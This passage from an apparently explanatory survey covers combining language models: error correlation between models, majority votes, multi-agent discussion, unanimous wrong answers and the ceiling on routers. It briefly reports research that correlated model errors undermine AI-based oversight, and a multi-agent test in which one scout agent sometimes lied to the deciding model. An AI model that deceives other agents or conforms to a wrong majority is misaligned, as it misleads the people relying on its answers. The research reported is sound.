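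Both values of ρ come from real models. Turkmen and colleagues turned medical exam questions into true-or-false questions, gave them to 12 models and estimated an average ρ of 0.55. ρ was about 0.7 to 0.8 for pairs of models from the same family and about 0.4 to 0.5 for pairs from different families. When models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, the average ρ was 0.90, although the models were 91% to 96% accurate.

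This ρ is the correlation between the hidden totals, which is higher than the correlation between the errors. It therefore should not be used in the formula for the effective number of voters. At an error rate of 10%, hidden correlations of 0.55 and 0.90 correspond to error correlations of about 0.28 and 0.65. The floor formula also assumes that all members are equally accurate and equally correlated. A new member that errs on different questions than the others can bring the error rate below that floor.

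### How alike the errors of real models are

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, this happened 42.3% of the time on average. Random picks among the wrong options would have matched 12.7% of the time. Every pair on that leaderboard exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Stanford's Helm leaderboard.

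Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared characteristic raises the rate at which two models agree on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and having the same architecture added 7.6. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. They also estimated that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers more often than two average models do, by 5.0 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 13.5 points on Helm. Choosing the most accurate models from different companies can therefore produce a group whose mistakes are more alike than those of weaker models.

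However, this measure leaves out how often two models both get the same question wrong. Two models might rarely miss the same question but pick the same wrong option when they do. Each could then correct most of the other's mistakes, with a third model breaking ties.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that covers both parts, called CAPA, or κₚ. Like Cohen's kappa, it divides the agreement above the expected level by the largest possible excess over that level.

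The observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. On questions with four options, two such models that are each 90% accurate would both be right 81% of the time and give the same wrong answer 0.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. For two models that are each 50% accurate, it is 33.3%. If each pair actually agrees on 90% of the questions, κₚ is 0.46 for the accurate pair and 0.85 for the inaccurate one. An older measure, error consistency, also adjusts for accuracy but counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

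Goel and colleagues used this measure to compare 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This supports what Kim and colleagues found, using a measure that already allows for the fact that accurate models have less room to disagree. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

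Numerical answers show more about an error than multiple-choice answers do, because the error has a size and a direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models 529 Fermi problems, which call for a rough estimate. They collected about 2.5 million answers and measured each error in powers of ten. They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its runs share, and the run's difference from that average, which averaging across runs can cancel.

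Runs of the same model shared almost all of their error. The errors of two runs typically had a correlation of 0.906 across the questions, so 30 runs were equivalent to 1.1 independent runs. Combining 30 runs reduced a model's error by a median of only 1.7%. If each model's answers had been centred on the truth, with errors of the same size, combining 30 runs would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

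Different models also made similar errors. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other near two million. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this common trend, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and answered without extended reasoning, so larger reasoning models might make less similar errors.

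### Hard questions and common training

Two models may miss the same question because it is hard or because they learned the same error. A hard question here means one that a model with quite different training would also miss. Its wording may be ambiguous, it may need more steps than current models can manage, or the official answer may be wrong. In the other case, the two models may have learned a popular misconception from the same web pages, and a model trained on other text would answer correctly.

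Adding a different model to the vote can remove errors that come from training, as long as the new model did not learn the same mistake. It helps little on hard questions, because the new model will probably fail on them too. A high error correlation makes the vote less effective in either case, but choosing different models can lower it only when it comes from training.

Kohli tried to separate these causes by sorting the sentence pairs into three levels of difficulty, based on how much the hundred people had disagreed about them, and then shuffling each model's errors among the pairs within a level. Models still made more errors on difficult pairs, but the shuffle removed any other reason for them to fail on the same pairs. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Difficulty also explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real vote and the simulated independent one, or 13.5% with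 ten levels.

These figures probably understate the effect of hard questions. People may readily agree on a sentence pair that nearly every language model gets wrong, and the shuffle would then treat the models' common failure as unrelated to difficulty. Goel and colleagues used a different check and found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič say they can't identify the cause from their correlations, though they ruled out wrong official answers as the main cause. They found possible errors in 5.5% of the official answers, and removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

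A different approach is to ask whether models that produce less similar text also make less similar mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a compression program. Compression saves space by reusing patterns, so two texts that share many patterns take up less space compressed together than separately. The researchers used the space saved, adjusted for how often each character appears, to estimate how similar two models are.

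They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. Some wrong options attract nearly every model, so for each pair they used the other 36 models to estimate how much agreement a question's wrong options would produce anyway, and corrected for it. The remaining agreement averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 among those with the least similar, where 0 is chance. After they controlled for accuracy and for similarity in meaning, the rank correlation between difference in text and shared mistakes was −0.216, which is modest but had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. All the pairs answered the same questions, so hard questions alone can't explain why some pairs shared fewer mistakes than others, though they may explain part of the agreement that remained even among the least similar pairs.

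Company names are a less reliable guide to such differences. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. Each of the three most correlated pairs joined models from different companies, with the highest correlation, 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items. Turkmen and colleagues found a much larger difference between families on their medical questions. Anyone choosing models for a vote would do better to measure error correlations on a sample of the intended questions than to rely on company names.

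Even when mixing models helps, the gain may be small. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the mixed group's error was 6.6% lower than the average for groups of five runs of one model.

### What a divided vote shows

Models on a panel can disagree often even when the majority is almost always right, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the vote has failed. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel would disagree if all of Condorcet's premises held. They counted a panel as visibly split when at least two advisers were on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel is visibly split about 61% of the time, because an average of two advisers are wrong on each question.

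Both a correct majority and a visible split become almost certain as the panel grows, but at different rates. With *N* advisers of accuracy *p*, the probability of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))ᴺ. The probability of no visible split, meaning that at most one adviser disagrees with the rest, shrinks roughly like pᴺ. The two rates are equal when 4(1 − p) = p, at an accuracy of 80%. A correct majority is always more likely than a visible split if accuracy is 80% or higher, but at lower accuracies the split becomes more likely once the panel is large enough. This happens at 14 advisers if they are 70% accurate and at six if they are 60% accurate.

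A narrow vote is still a reason to be less confident in that particular answer. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. If the advisers err independently, the odds that the majority is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the vote's margin, where p is each adviser's accuracy. For an 8 to 6 vote, that is (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1. A vote of 51 to 49 among 100 such advisers would give the same odds, because the margin is also 2.

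Very frequent agreement among models can be a sign that they share errors. Nine independent judges as accurate as Kohli's would all be correct on about 29 of 1,000 pairs, but Kohli's models were all correct on 290 and all wrong on 51. Easy pairs account for some of the extra agreement, and shared errors for much of the rest. The nine models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

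## What discussion adds to a vote, and what it takes away

Discussion before a vote lets models change their answers, which sometimes overturns a wrong majority that a vote alone would have kept. But some of those changes replace right answers with wrong ones.

### How a message changes an answer

A model can correct a wrong majority by giving an argument that the other members can check. A model that overlooked the time difference in the train question may still detect the missing step when it reads a worked solution. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* cites earlier evidence that language models are often better at judging answers than at producing them.

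Discussion can also help when only one model has a relevant fact. If several models search the web separately and only one finds that clocks at the destination are an hour ahead, the others may reason correctly from the information they have and still be wrong. The model that found the time difference could correct them all by sharing it in a single sentence.

In a discussion, the other members have to recognise the better argument, which is harder when the evidence is ambiguous. Research on human groups separates "demonstrable" tasks, where a member can prove the answer to the others, from "judgmental" tasks, where nobody can. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, argues that discussion should therefore help more with arithmetic than with deciding whether news reports satisfy the terms of a bet.

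A member may also give up a right answer because it is outnumbered. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member shared it. Promising the models a payoff for each correct answer did not make them keep right answers more often.

Estornell and Liu directly tested whether models follow the majority. They prompted a chosen number of 11 models to argue for one randomly selected answer and the rest to argue for another, then showed all 11 replies to a further model. The more replies supported an answer, the more likely the model was to give it, whether or not it was correct.

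However, the reasoning in a message has its own effect on whether a model changes its answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) showed models different parts of a message from a member that disagreed with them. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, seeing only the other member's answer multiplied the odds of switching to it by about 1.8, while seeing the reasoning without the final answer multiplied them by about 3.7. Labelling another member's text as the model's own earlier reply, without changing the wording, also gave it more weight.

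Batra and colleagues also made models answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. Of the answers that Qwen changed during discussion, 65% had already changed by that point, compared with 22% of those it changed while working alone. A model may therefore write its explanation after it has already changed its answer, so a transcript is weak evidence that a good argument caused the change.

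### Whether discussion should help on average

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) use a mathematical model to argue that voting explains most of the gain usually credited to discussion. In their model, each member keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to its count. In each round, the member reads every reply it is shown, along with its own, and adds one to the count for the answer each reply gives.

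Suppose five members each start with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If four of the five first replies are right, every member moves to (3 + 4)/(5 + 5), or 70%. If only two are right, every member moves to 50%. On average three are right, which leaves the members at 60%. Each member's belief in the right answer is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds whenever a member's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the members it reads. Copies of one model that all read each other meet this condition.

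The theorem is about a single member's belief, and discussion can still make the group's final vote slightly less accurate. In the example, a vote on the first replies is right 68.3% of the time, but a new vote after one round of discussion is right 66.7% of the time. Each member is as accurate as before, but because they have all read the same replies, they are more likely to be wrong together.

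Hu and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion from different assumptions, which Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set beside those of Choi and colleagues. In Hu's model, a member uses the question and the replies to infer an underlying idea, called a latent concept, and then answers according to it. In the train question, one concept might be "correct for the clocks" and another "ignore the clocks". The member weighs each concept by how well it explains everything in the prompt:

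P(concept | question, replies) ∝ P(concept) × P(question | concept) × Πⱼ P(replyⱼ | concept).

Suppose the two concepts start out equally probable, and a member reads three replies that ignore the clocks and one worked solution that corrects for them. If each of the three replies is three times as probable under "ignore" as under "correct", together they favour "ignore" by 27 to 1. If the worked solution is 50 times as probable under "correct", the overall odds are 50 to 27 in favour of correcting, whereas counting answers alone would favour ignoring the clocks by three to one.

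Hu and colleagues assume that a member's next reply depends on the question and the earlier replies only through the concept the member infers from them. They also assume that at least one first reply, which they call a correct seed, fits the true concept better than it fits any other. Under these assumptions and some further technical conditions, they prove that discussion produces the right answer more often than a vote on the first replies. As an intermediate step, they prove that a group with a correct seed does better in the next round than it would have done without one. This intermediate result does not imply that the group does better than it did before the discussion.

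The two theories disagree about how much weight a reply carries. Choi and colleagues count every reply equally, however good its argument, while Hu and colleagues let a strong argument outweigh several weak ones. Yoa and colleagues consider the theories compatible. In their view, discussion is neutral when members and information are symmetric, and it helps when one reply carries a much stronger signal. Batra and colleagues measured the larger effect for reasoning, which suggests that models do more than count replies. But Hu's result also requires right arguments to be more convincing than wrong ones, and the measured effect includes both kinds.

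Estornell and Liu use almost the same latent-concept model as Hu and colleagues, but they use it to show how discussion can go wrong. The evidence from each reply is multiplied together, so enough repetition outweighs a strong argument. In the train example, one more reply that ignores the clocks would change the odds to 81 to 50 against the right answer. Estornell and Liu prove that, in a group of identical models, the probability that another round changes the favoured concept falls towards zero as the group grows. They also prove that the members' average accuracy at the end is lower when more of them share a misconception. Adding models trained on much the same text would not fix this.

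Their experiments used models released between 2022 and 2024. On three of four benchmarks, discussion helped less when the first replies were more alike, which fits the theory. The exception was arithmetic, where their measure of text similarity works poorly. They compared discussion only with single models, so we can't tell from their results whether it beats a vote.

### Discussion against a vote on the same questions

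Choi and colleagues did make that comparison. They gave seven benchmarks to groups of five copies of a small model and counted the answers before and after discussion. These are the average accuracies when every member read every other member's reply:

| Model | One member | Vote | Discussion, 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
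| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

Voting scored higher than discussion on average with both models, but Qwen's difference came from one benchmark, arithmetic. There, voting scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%, which is less than one member working alone. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen's two methods were within half a point of each other on average. Llama's discussion groups trailed the vote by about 2.5 points even without arithmetic.

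Arithmetic answers can be shown to be right or wrong, so good arguments should have won more easily there than on most tasks. Estornell and Liu did see a large gain in arithmetic accuracy, from 53% for a single GPT-3.5 to 88% for six copies in discussion. Proofs evidently help only when the models check them, and whether they do seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

The best evidence that discussion can overturn wrong majorities comes from a study by Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues (2025), *Collaborative intelligence in AI*. They gave 325 questions from the United States medical licensing exam to five copies of GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Whenever the copies disagreed, a facilitator, also run on GPT-4, summarised their reasoning, wrote a question about the point in dispute and asked them all to answer again, repeating this until all five agreed.

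In one case, the exam question was how a woman's cardiovascular reflexes respond when she moves from standing to lying down. Three members said that the pressure sensors in the neck would become more active, while two expected them to become less active or stay stable. The facilitator asked whether the body's success in keeping blood pressure steady could reduce the need for those sensors, or whether the rise in pressure would stimulate them anyway. This question directed all the members to the same disputed point, and a vote has no equivalent step.

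Discussion followed 65 first-round votes that were not unanimous:

| First vote | Right after discussion | Wrong after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 44 | 2 |
| Wrong | 10 | 9 |

The council corrected 10 of 19 wrong majorities, or 53%, and overturned 2 of 46 right ones. These are the rescue and loss rates used earlier, but measured against the first vote instead of a single member. The odds ratio is 10/2, or 5, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 22.8. The interval is wide because only 12 results changed. Overall accuracy rose from about 92% to 95%.

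Shaikh and colleagues did not test how much of this improvement came from exchanging arguments. Some of it might have come from the facilitator's summaries, or from giving GPT-4 several more attempts at questions that were difficult for it. A control group whose members reconsidered the same questions alone would have helped separate these causes.

Batra and colleagues included such a control. Three copies of a small model (roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters) either discussed a question for three rounds or revised their answers alone for three rounds. Discussion beat the first vote by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and by 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, where the difference could be chance.

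But discussion also produced more unanimous wrong answers than revising alone did, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. In some of these cases, the majority was wrong.

Wynn and colleagues found larger losses in mixed groups. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and compared the accuracy of their votes before and after two rounds of discussion. All ten groups became less accurate on commonsense questions, by 0.8 to 8.0 points, and seven became less accurate on a broad test of knowledge. Six improved on school mathematics. Some of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, since each test used samples of 100 questions, repeated five times.

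The weakest model often caused the losses. A group of two copies of Llama and one of Mistral lost about seven or eight points on each of the three benchmarks, but a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two copies of Llama gained 4.4 points on mathematics and 3.0 on the knowledge test. Across all the groups, members changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Kota's study appears to show the greatest harm from discussion. Three models read the same news reports and decided how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. A vote among their separate answers was right 82.9% of the time, while a second run with discussion was right 76.1% of the time. Kota attributes the drop to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but the study's own counts suggest another cause.

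During the discussion, however, the models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers. They replaced 45 right answers with wrong ones and 43 wrong answers with right ones. A net loss of two answers can't lower accuracy by almost seven points. The first-round answers were already worse in the discussion run. When all three models agreed at the start, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% in the run without discussion. The procedure up to that point was supposed to be the same, so something else must have differed between the runs.

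Models lost right answers about as often as they gained them, as the martingale model predicts. An OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-5 nano in one place and GPT-4o in another, did worst, losing 26 right answers and gaining 16. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 16% of the time. DeepSeek V3 lost three and gained nine.

These studies give little reason to expect discussion to do much better than a vote when every member has the same information. But most of the studies used small or old models, and stronger models may be better at telling good arguments from bad.

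### Facts that only one member has

A vote is weakest when the decisive information is spread across the members. Psychologists study this situation in people with "hidden profile" tasks, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adapts one for language models. Four copies of a model choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts all four know favour the worse option, but each copy also has facts of its own, and these should settle the choice in favour of the better one.

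After discussing the choice, the copies voted. For most of the models, groups chose the better option in only 17% to 36% of runs, well below the 50% expected from coin tosses, because the shared facts misled them. Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest performer, chose correctly in about 85%. A single copy that held all the facts chose correctly in nearly 100%. Each figure comes from 400 runs.

The result for Mythos 5 is strong evidence that discussion can do what a vote can't, because without discussion the members would have had to vote mainly on the misleading facts they had in common. But even this model scored about 15 points lower than a single copy given all the facts, so putting all the documents in one prompt is better when practical.

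Human groups fail in much the same way. They keep discussing what everyone already knows, and a member who knows something the others don't either doesn't mention it or doesn't press it once the others seem to agree. Members therefore have to share what only they know and take seriously what only one other member knows.

Making models more willing to believe a claim from a single source would create a different problem. In another test, Anthropic had a model choose a route using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, without warning it that any might be unreliable. Trusting every scout lowered the model's accuracy. A prompt that makes members more sceptical might protect them from a liar but also lead them to reject a true fact that only one member knows, so they need some way to judge which single source to believe.

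### Errors that nobody disputes

Shaikh and colleagues' council held no discussion when all five copies gave the same first answer. Seven of its 17 final errors came from these unanimous answers. Any procedure that starts discussion only when answers differ will miss mistakes of this kind.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how common unanimous wrong answers are in a system that samples eight answers from one model, Qwen3-8B. If the answers differ, the system retrieves medical documents about the disagreement and asks again, for up to eight rounds. It stops as soon as all eight agree. On three sets of medical questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round on 55% to 59% of questions, and 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong in the three sets. On a fourth set, written for experts, all eight agreed in the first round on 29% of questions,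 and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

Answers that agreed early were still more likely to be correct than answers that agreed late. On MedQA, the first of the three sets, the error rate was 13.4% when the answers agreed immediately and 58.2% when they agreed in the fourth round. Harder questions take longer, which explains some of the difference. The system's prompt also includes an instruction to answer towards "lower entropy" in later rounds, which effectively means to converge.

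The researchers then tried to overturn the unanimous answers. They had the model write search queries to find documents that might contradict its answer, then sampled eight new answers with the retrieved documents in the prompt, which also told the model to play devil's advocate. They counted an answer as overturned if it no longer had a majority. Across the three sets, this happened to 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

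The documents made the difference, and asking a model to argue with itself evidently adds little if it has nothing new to argue from. On MedQA, an instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of the 746 unanimous answers when no documents came with it. Irrelevant documents overturned 1% of the wrong answers. Documents chosen to contradict the answer, given with a neutral instruction, overturned 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones.

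These percentages make the method look more useful for correction than it is. Of the 746 answers, 100 were wrong and 646 were right, so the neutral test overturned about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones. Replacing every overturned answer would have lowered accuracy, even if all 12 wrong answers had been replaced with correct ones. The test works somewhat better as a warning sign, since about a third of the overturned answers were wrong. But about 12% of the answers that survived were also wrong, only slightly below the original 13.4%.

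*Unanimously Wrong* does better by counting how many of the eight new answers changed and comparing the reasons behind the original eight. An answer is more suspect if the eight runs reach it for reasons that don't support one another. With both signals, the system could answer 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions with an error rate of 9.0% and refer the others to a doctor.

Discussion can also create unanimous errors. After 12 rounds in Batra and colleagues' experiment, 94% to 99% of the groups that had begun divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% when members revised alone. The effective number of voters, out of three, was between 1.02 and 1.07 after discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when members worked alone. Anyone who uses agreement to decide which answers to trust is therefore safer recording the first votes, before members have read each other's replies.

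### Choices that change the result

Long discussions are seldom worthwhile. In Choi and colleagues' tests, average accuracy fell between the second round and the fifth for both models. Wynn and colleagues found that members that had kept a right answer through the first round were more likely to give it up in the second. Shaikh and colleagues' council ran until everyone agreed, which took an average of 2.4 to 4.1 rounds depending on the exam. It was still more accurate than the vote, perhaps because the facilitator kept the members focused on the point in dispute.

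In Choi and colleagues' experiments, going from one member to five generally raised accuracy, as a larger vote without discussion would have done. If every member reads every other member's reply, five members read 20 replies in each round and ten members read 90. Accuracy was about the same when each member read only some of the others' replies. It was much lower when one central member combined the replies in each round, averaging 65.5% for Qwen and 60.9% for Llama after two rounds, both below a single member. These were small models, but the result is a reason to test a central member before relying on one.

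**Keeping right answers.** Choi and colleagues also tried a rule under which a member that gave the right answer could never change it. After five rounds, Qwen's average was 82.9%, about 12 points higher than in ordinary discussion and six points higher than the vote. No real system could apply this rule, because it requires knowing the answers, and it also makes lucky guesses permanent. But the experiment suggests that members reach many right answers during discussion and then abandon them. Two practical versions, which used the majority's answer as a stand-in for the truth, raised the five-round average to about 75% or 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

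Yoa and colleagues avoid most of the computation that discussion requires by having one model, the leader, answer first. The system consults other models one at a time, and only if the leader's token probabilities suggest uncertainty. It uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single model. Its weakness is that it consults no other model when the leader is confident but wrong.

If members gave more weight to replies stated with more confidence, and right replies tended to be more confident, discussion would raise accuracy on average. In the earlier example of five members with three right first replies, equal weights leave each member at 60%. If the right replies counted for 1.5 each and the wrong ones for 0.75, each member would move to (3 + 4.5)/(5 + 4.5 + 1.5), or 68%.

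Language models often sound certain when they are wrong. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to state its confidence accurately. Up to a scaling factor, the reward is log(*w*) when the answer is right and log(1 − *w*) when it is wrong, where *w* is the stated confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time gets its highest average reward, −0.61, by stating 70%, whereas always stating 95% gives −0.93. The training also rewards correct answers after the model has read the others' confidence scores, so that it learns to use them.

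Without such training, stated confidence may not help when models disagree, which is when it matters most. Weighting Kota's votes by confidence raised accuracy from 82.9% to 83.4%, a difference of six questions. When all three models agreed, the more confident answers were 97.9% accurate and the rest were 75.4% accurate. When the models disagreed, confidence was nearly useless, with accuracy of 56.5% when average confidence was high and 58.2% when it was low.

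**Diverse first answers.** Zhu and colleagues also sample more first answers than they need and start the discussion with the set that has the largest number of different answers. This makes it more likely that at least one model begins with the right answer. They report that their methods beat both ordinary discussion and a majority vote across six benchmarks.

Choosing answers for variety discards information about how common each one was. If eight of ten sampled answers are 6:35 and the other two are 7:35 and 8:35, a discussion among three members would start with one of each, with nothing to show that 6:35 had been by far the most common. Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety helps assumes that the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers rises. That assumption may not hold when the most common answer is usually right. Variety should help most on questions where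 the right answer is rare among the samples but the members can identify it when it appears in the discussion.

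## The questions that no member answers correctly

A vote can return only an answer that some member gave. If every model overlooks the time difference in the train question, no way of counting or weighting their answers will produce 6 hours 35 minutes. The share of such questions limits how accurate a vote can be. Most methods fall well short of that limit, though a chair or a discussion can in principle exceed it.

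### The ceiling on choosing among answers

The *all-wrong rate*, written β, is the share of questions that every member answers wrongly, so pool coverage equals 1 − β. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses β to set an upper limit on the accuracy of any method that always returns one of the members' answers. Plain and weighted votes do this, as do routers, which choose one model for each question, and cascades, which ask a cheap model first and turn to a stronger one if the cheap one's confidence seems low.

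The proof is short. When every member is wrong, every answer the method could return is wrong, so the method is wrong too. It can be right only on the other questions, which make up 1 − β of the total. A perfect picker, which finds a right answer whenever there is one, reaches this ceiling exactly. If the best member has accuracy *a*, the largest possible gain over it is

(1 − β) − a = (1 − a) − β,

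which is the share of questions the best member misses minus the share that all members miss.

In the eye-disease study, Gemini 3 Pro missed five of the 100 vignettes, and there were at most two that all four members of the flagship council missed. A council that chose the correct answer whenever any member gave it would therefore have beaten Gemini 3 Pro by three to five points, but the actual council tied with it.

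The ceiling comes from older work on combining classifiers, as Chen acknowledges. A developer can use it before building a router by marking every member on a sample of questions, counting those that all members missed and taking the lower end of the confidence interval for β. This gives an upper limit on what any router, vote or cascade could gain on similar questions. If the limit is too small to justify the extra cost, there is no need to build one. A low β means that the ceiling is high, but does not show that any real method will come near it.

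### Why error correlation does not reveal β

The members' error rates and error correlations are enough to calculate β only when there are two members. Suppose members A, B and C are each wrong on half of the questions, and A and B err independently, so each combination of A's and B's results occurs on a quarter of the questions. The table shows three ways in which C could err.

| Share of questions | A | B | C errs when exactly one of A and B errs | C errs independently | C errs when A and B are both right or both wrong |
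|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | right | right | right | wrong half the time | wrong |
| 1/4 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong half the time | right |
| 1/4 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong half the time | right |
| 1/4 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong half the time | wrong |
| **β** | | | **0** | **1/8** | **1/4** |

In all three cases, C is wrong on half of the questions that A misses and half of those that A gets right, and the same holds for B. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero and the effective number of voters is three, but β ranges from 0 to 1/4.

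The example also shows that a vote can often be wrong even when coverage is high. If the questions are true-or-false, coverage is 100% in the first pattern, but on three quarters of the questions two of the three members are wrong and outvote the third, so the vote is right only 25% of the time. In the last pattern, coverage is only 75%, but the vote is also right 75% of the time.

Correlations also gave misleading predictions for real models. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Under Turkmen and colleagues' model, the hidden totals of these 67 had an average correlation of 0.78, which predicts that all 67 would miss the same 2.1% of the problems. In fact, all 67 missed the same 5.2%, about 2.5 times as many (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Using each pair's own correlation instead of the average raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The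 prediction was accurate for pairs of models and fell further short as the groups grew.

Chen's explanation is that a small share π of questions defeats every model at once. If the models err independently at a rate α on all the others, then for *m* members

β = π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

Suppose all members fail on 5% of questions (π) and each independently gets 20% of the rest wrong (α). The share of questions that no member answers correctly (β) is then 5.8% for three members and 5.0% for ten, and it never falls below 5%. In Turkmen and colleagues' model, each member has some chance of being right on every question, so β shrinks towards zero as members are added.

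### What every model missed

Chen measured β directly on several tests, with these results:

| Test | Models | Questions missed by all | β (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0 to 8.1) |
| Hardest level of the same kind of mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3 to 7.3) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6 to 17.6) |
| GPQA science questions, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (0 to 3) |
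| GPQA science questions, no options | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2 to 22.0) |

On MATH-500, the best model scored 83.6%, and at least one model in the pool was right on 94.8% of the questions. Always picking a correct answer when there was one would therefore have added 11.2 points. On the multiple-choice version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 84.6% and at least one model was right on every question, so the possible gain was 15.4 points.

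These rates depend on very few questions. If three of the 17 MATH-500 problems that every model missed turned out to have wrong official answers, β would fall to 4.2%. For the programming test, Chen guarded against faulty marking by keeping only problems where a known correct program passed the checks used to mark the models. The 67 models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which now have successors. Chen left out versions designed for extended reasoning, which might have solved some of the 17 problems.

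The two GPQA results show how much question format matters. Chen removed the answer options and had five language models decide by majority vote whether each free answer matched the official one. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy on the shared questions fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%.

Guessing explains part of the difference. A model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. If 18 models guessed this way independently, the probability that all of them were wrong would be 0.75¹⁸, or 0.6%. For 52 models, it would be less than one in a million. Seeing the options also lets a model rule out wrong answers, or recognise a right one that it could not have produced.

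The size of the format effect is less certain than its direction. The free-answer pool had 18 models and the multiple-choice pool 52, and a smaller pool will usually have a higher β even if the format stays the same. The number of questions that all 18 models missed also depends on the judging rule. It would have been only three if one judge's approval had been enough, and 19 if all the judges had needed to agree. On the other hand, Chen had to leave out 51 questions for which some models gave no complete answer. These were harder on average, so including them would probably have raised β.

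### How much of the coverage routers and votes recover

Chen tested four routers with 15 models on 480 questions from an easier mix of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 92.3%, and 96.7% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Perfect routing would therefore have gained 4.4 points over the best model, or about 21 questions.

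The routers achieved almost none of this possible gain. One that learned from each question's words and subject scored 90.6% on questions held back from training, against 90.1% for the best single model, which is 9% of the possible gain (interval −67% to 50%). Two other trained routers, both more elaborate, did worse than always using the best single model. The fourth router, GPT-5-mini prompted with each question and a summary of every model's strengths, chose the best single model every time.

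Chen concludes that a question's wording gives little clue to which strong model will be right when they disagree. That is plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it because choosing the right model could have corrected so few answers. Chen did not train routers on the harder tests, where routing could have improved accuracy more.

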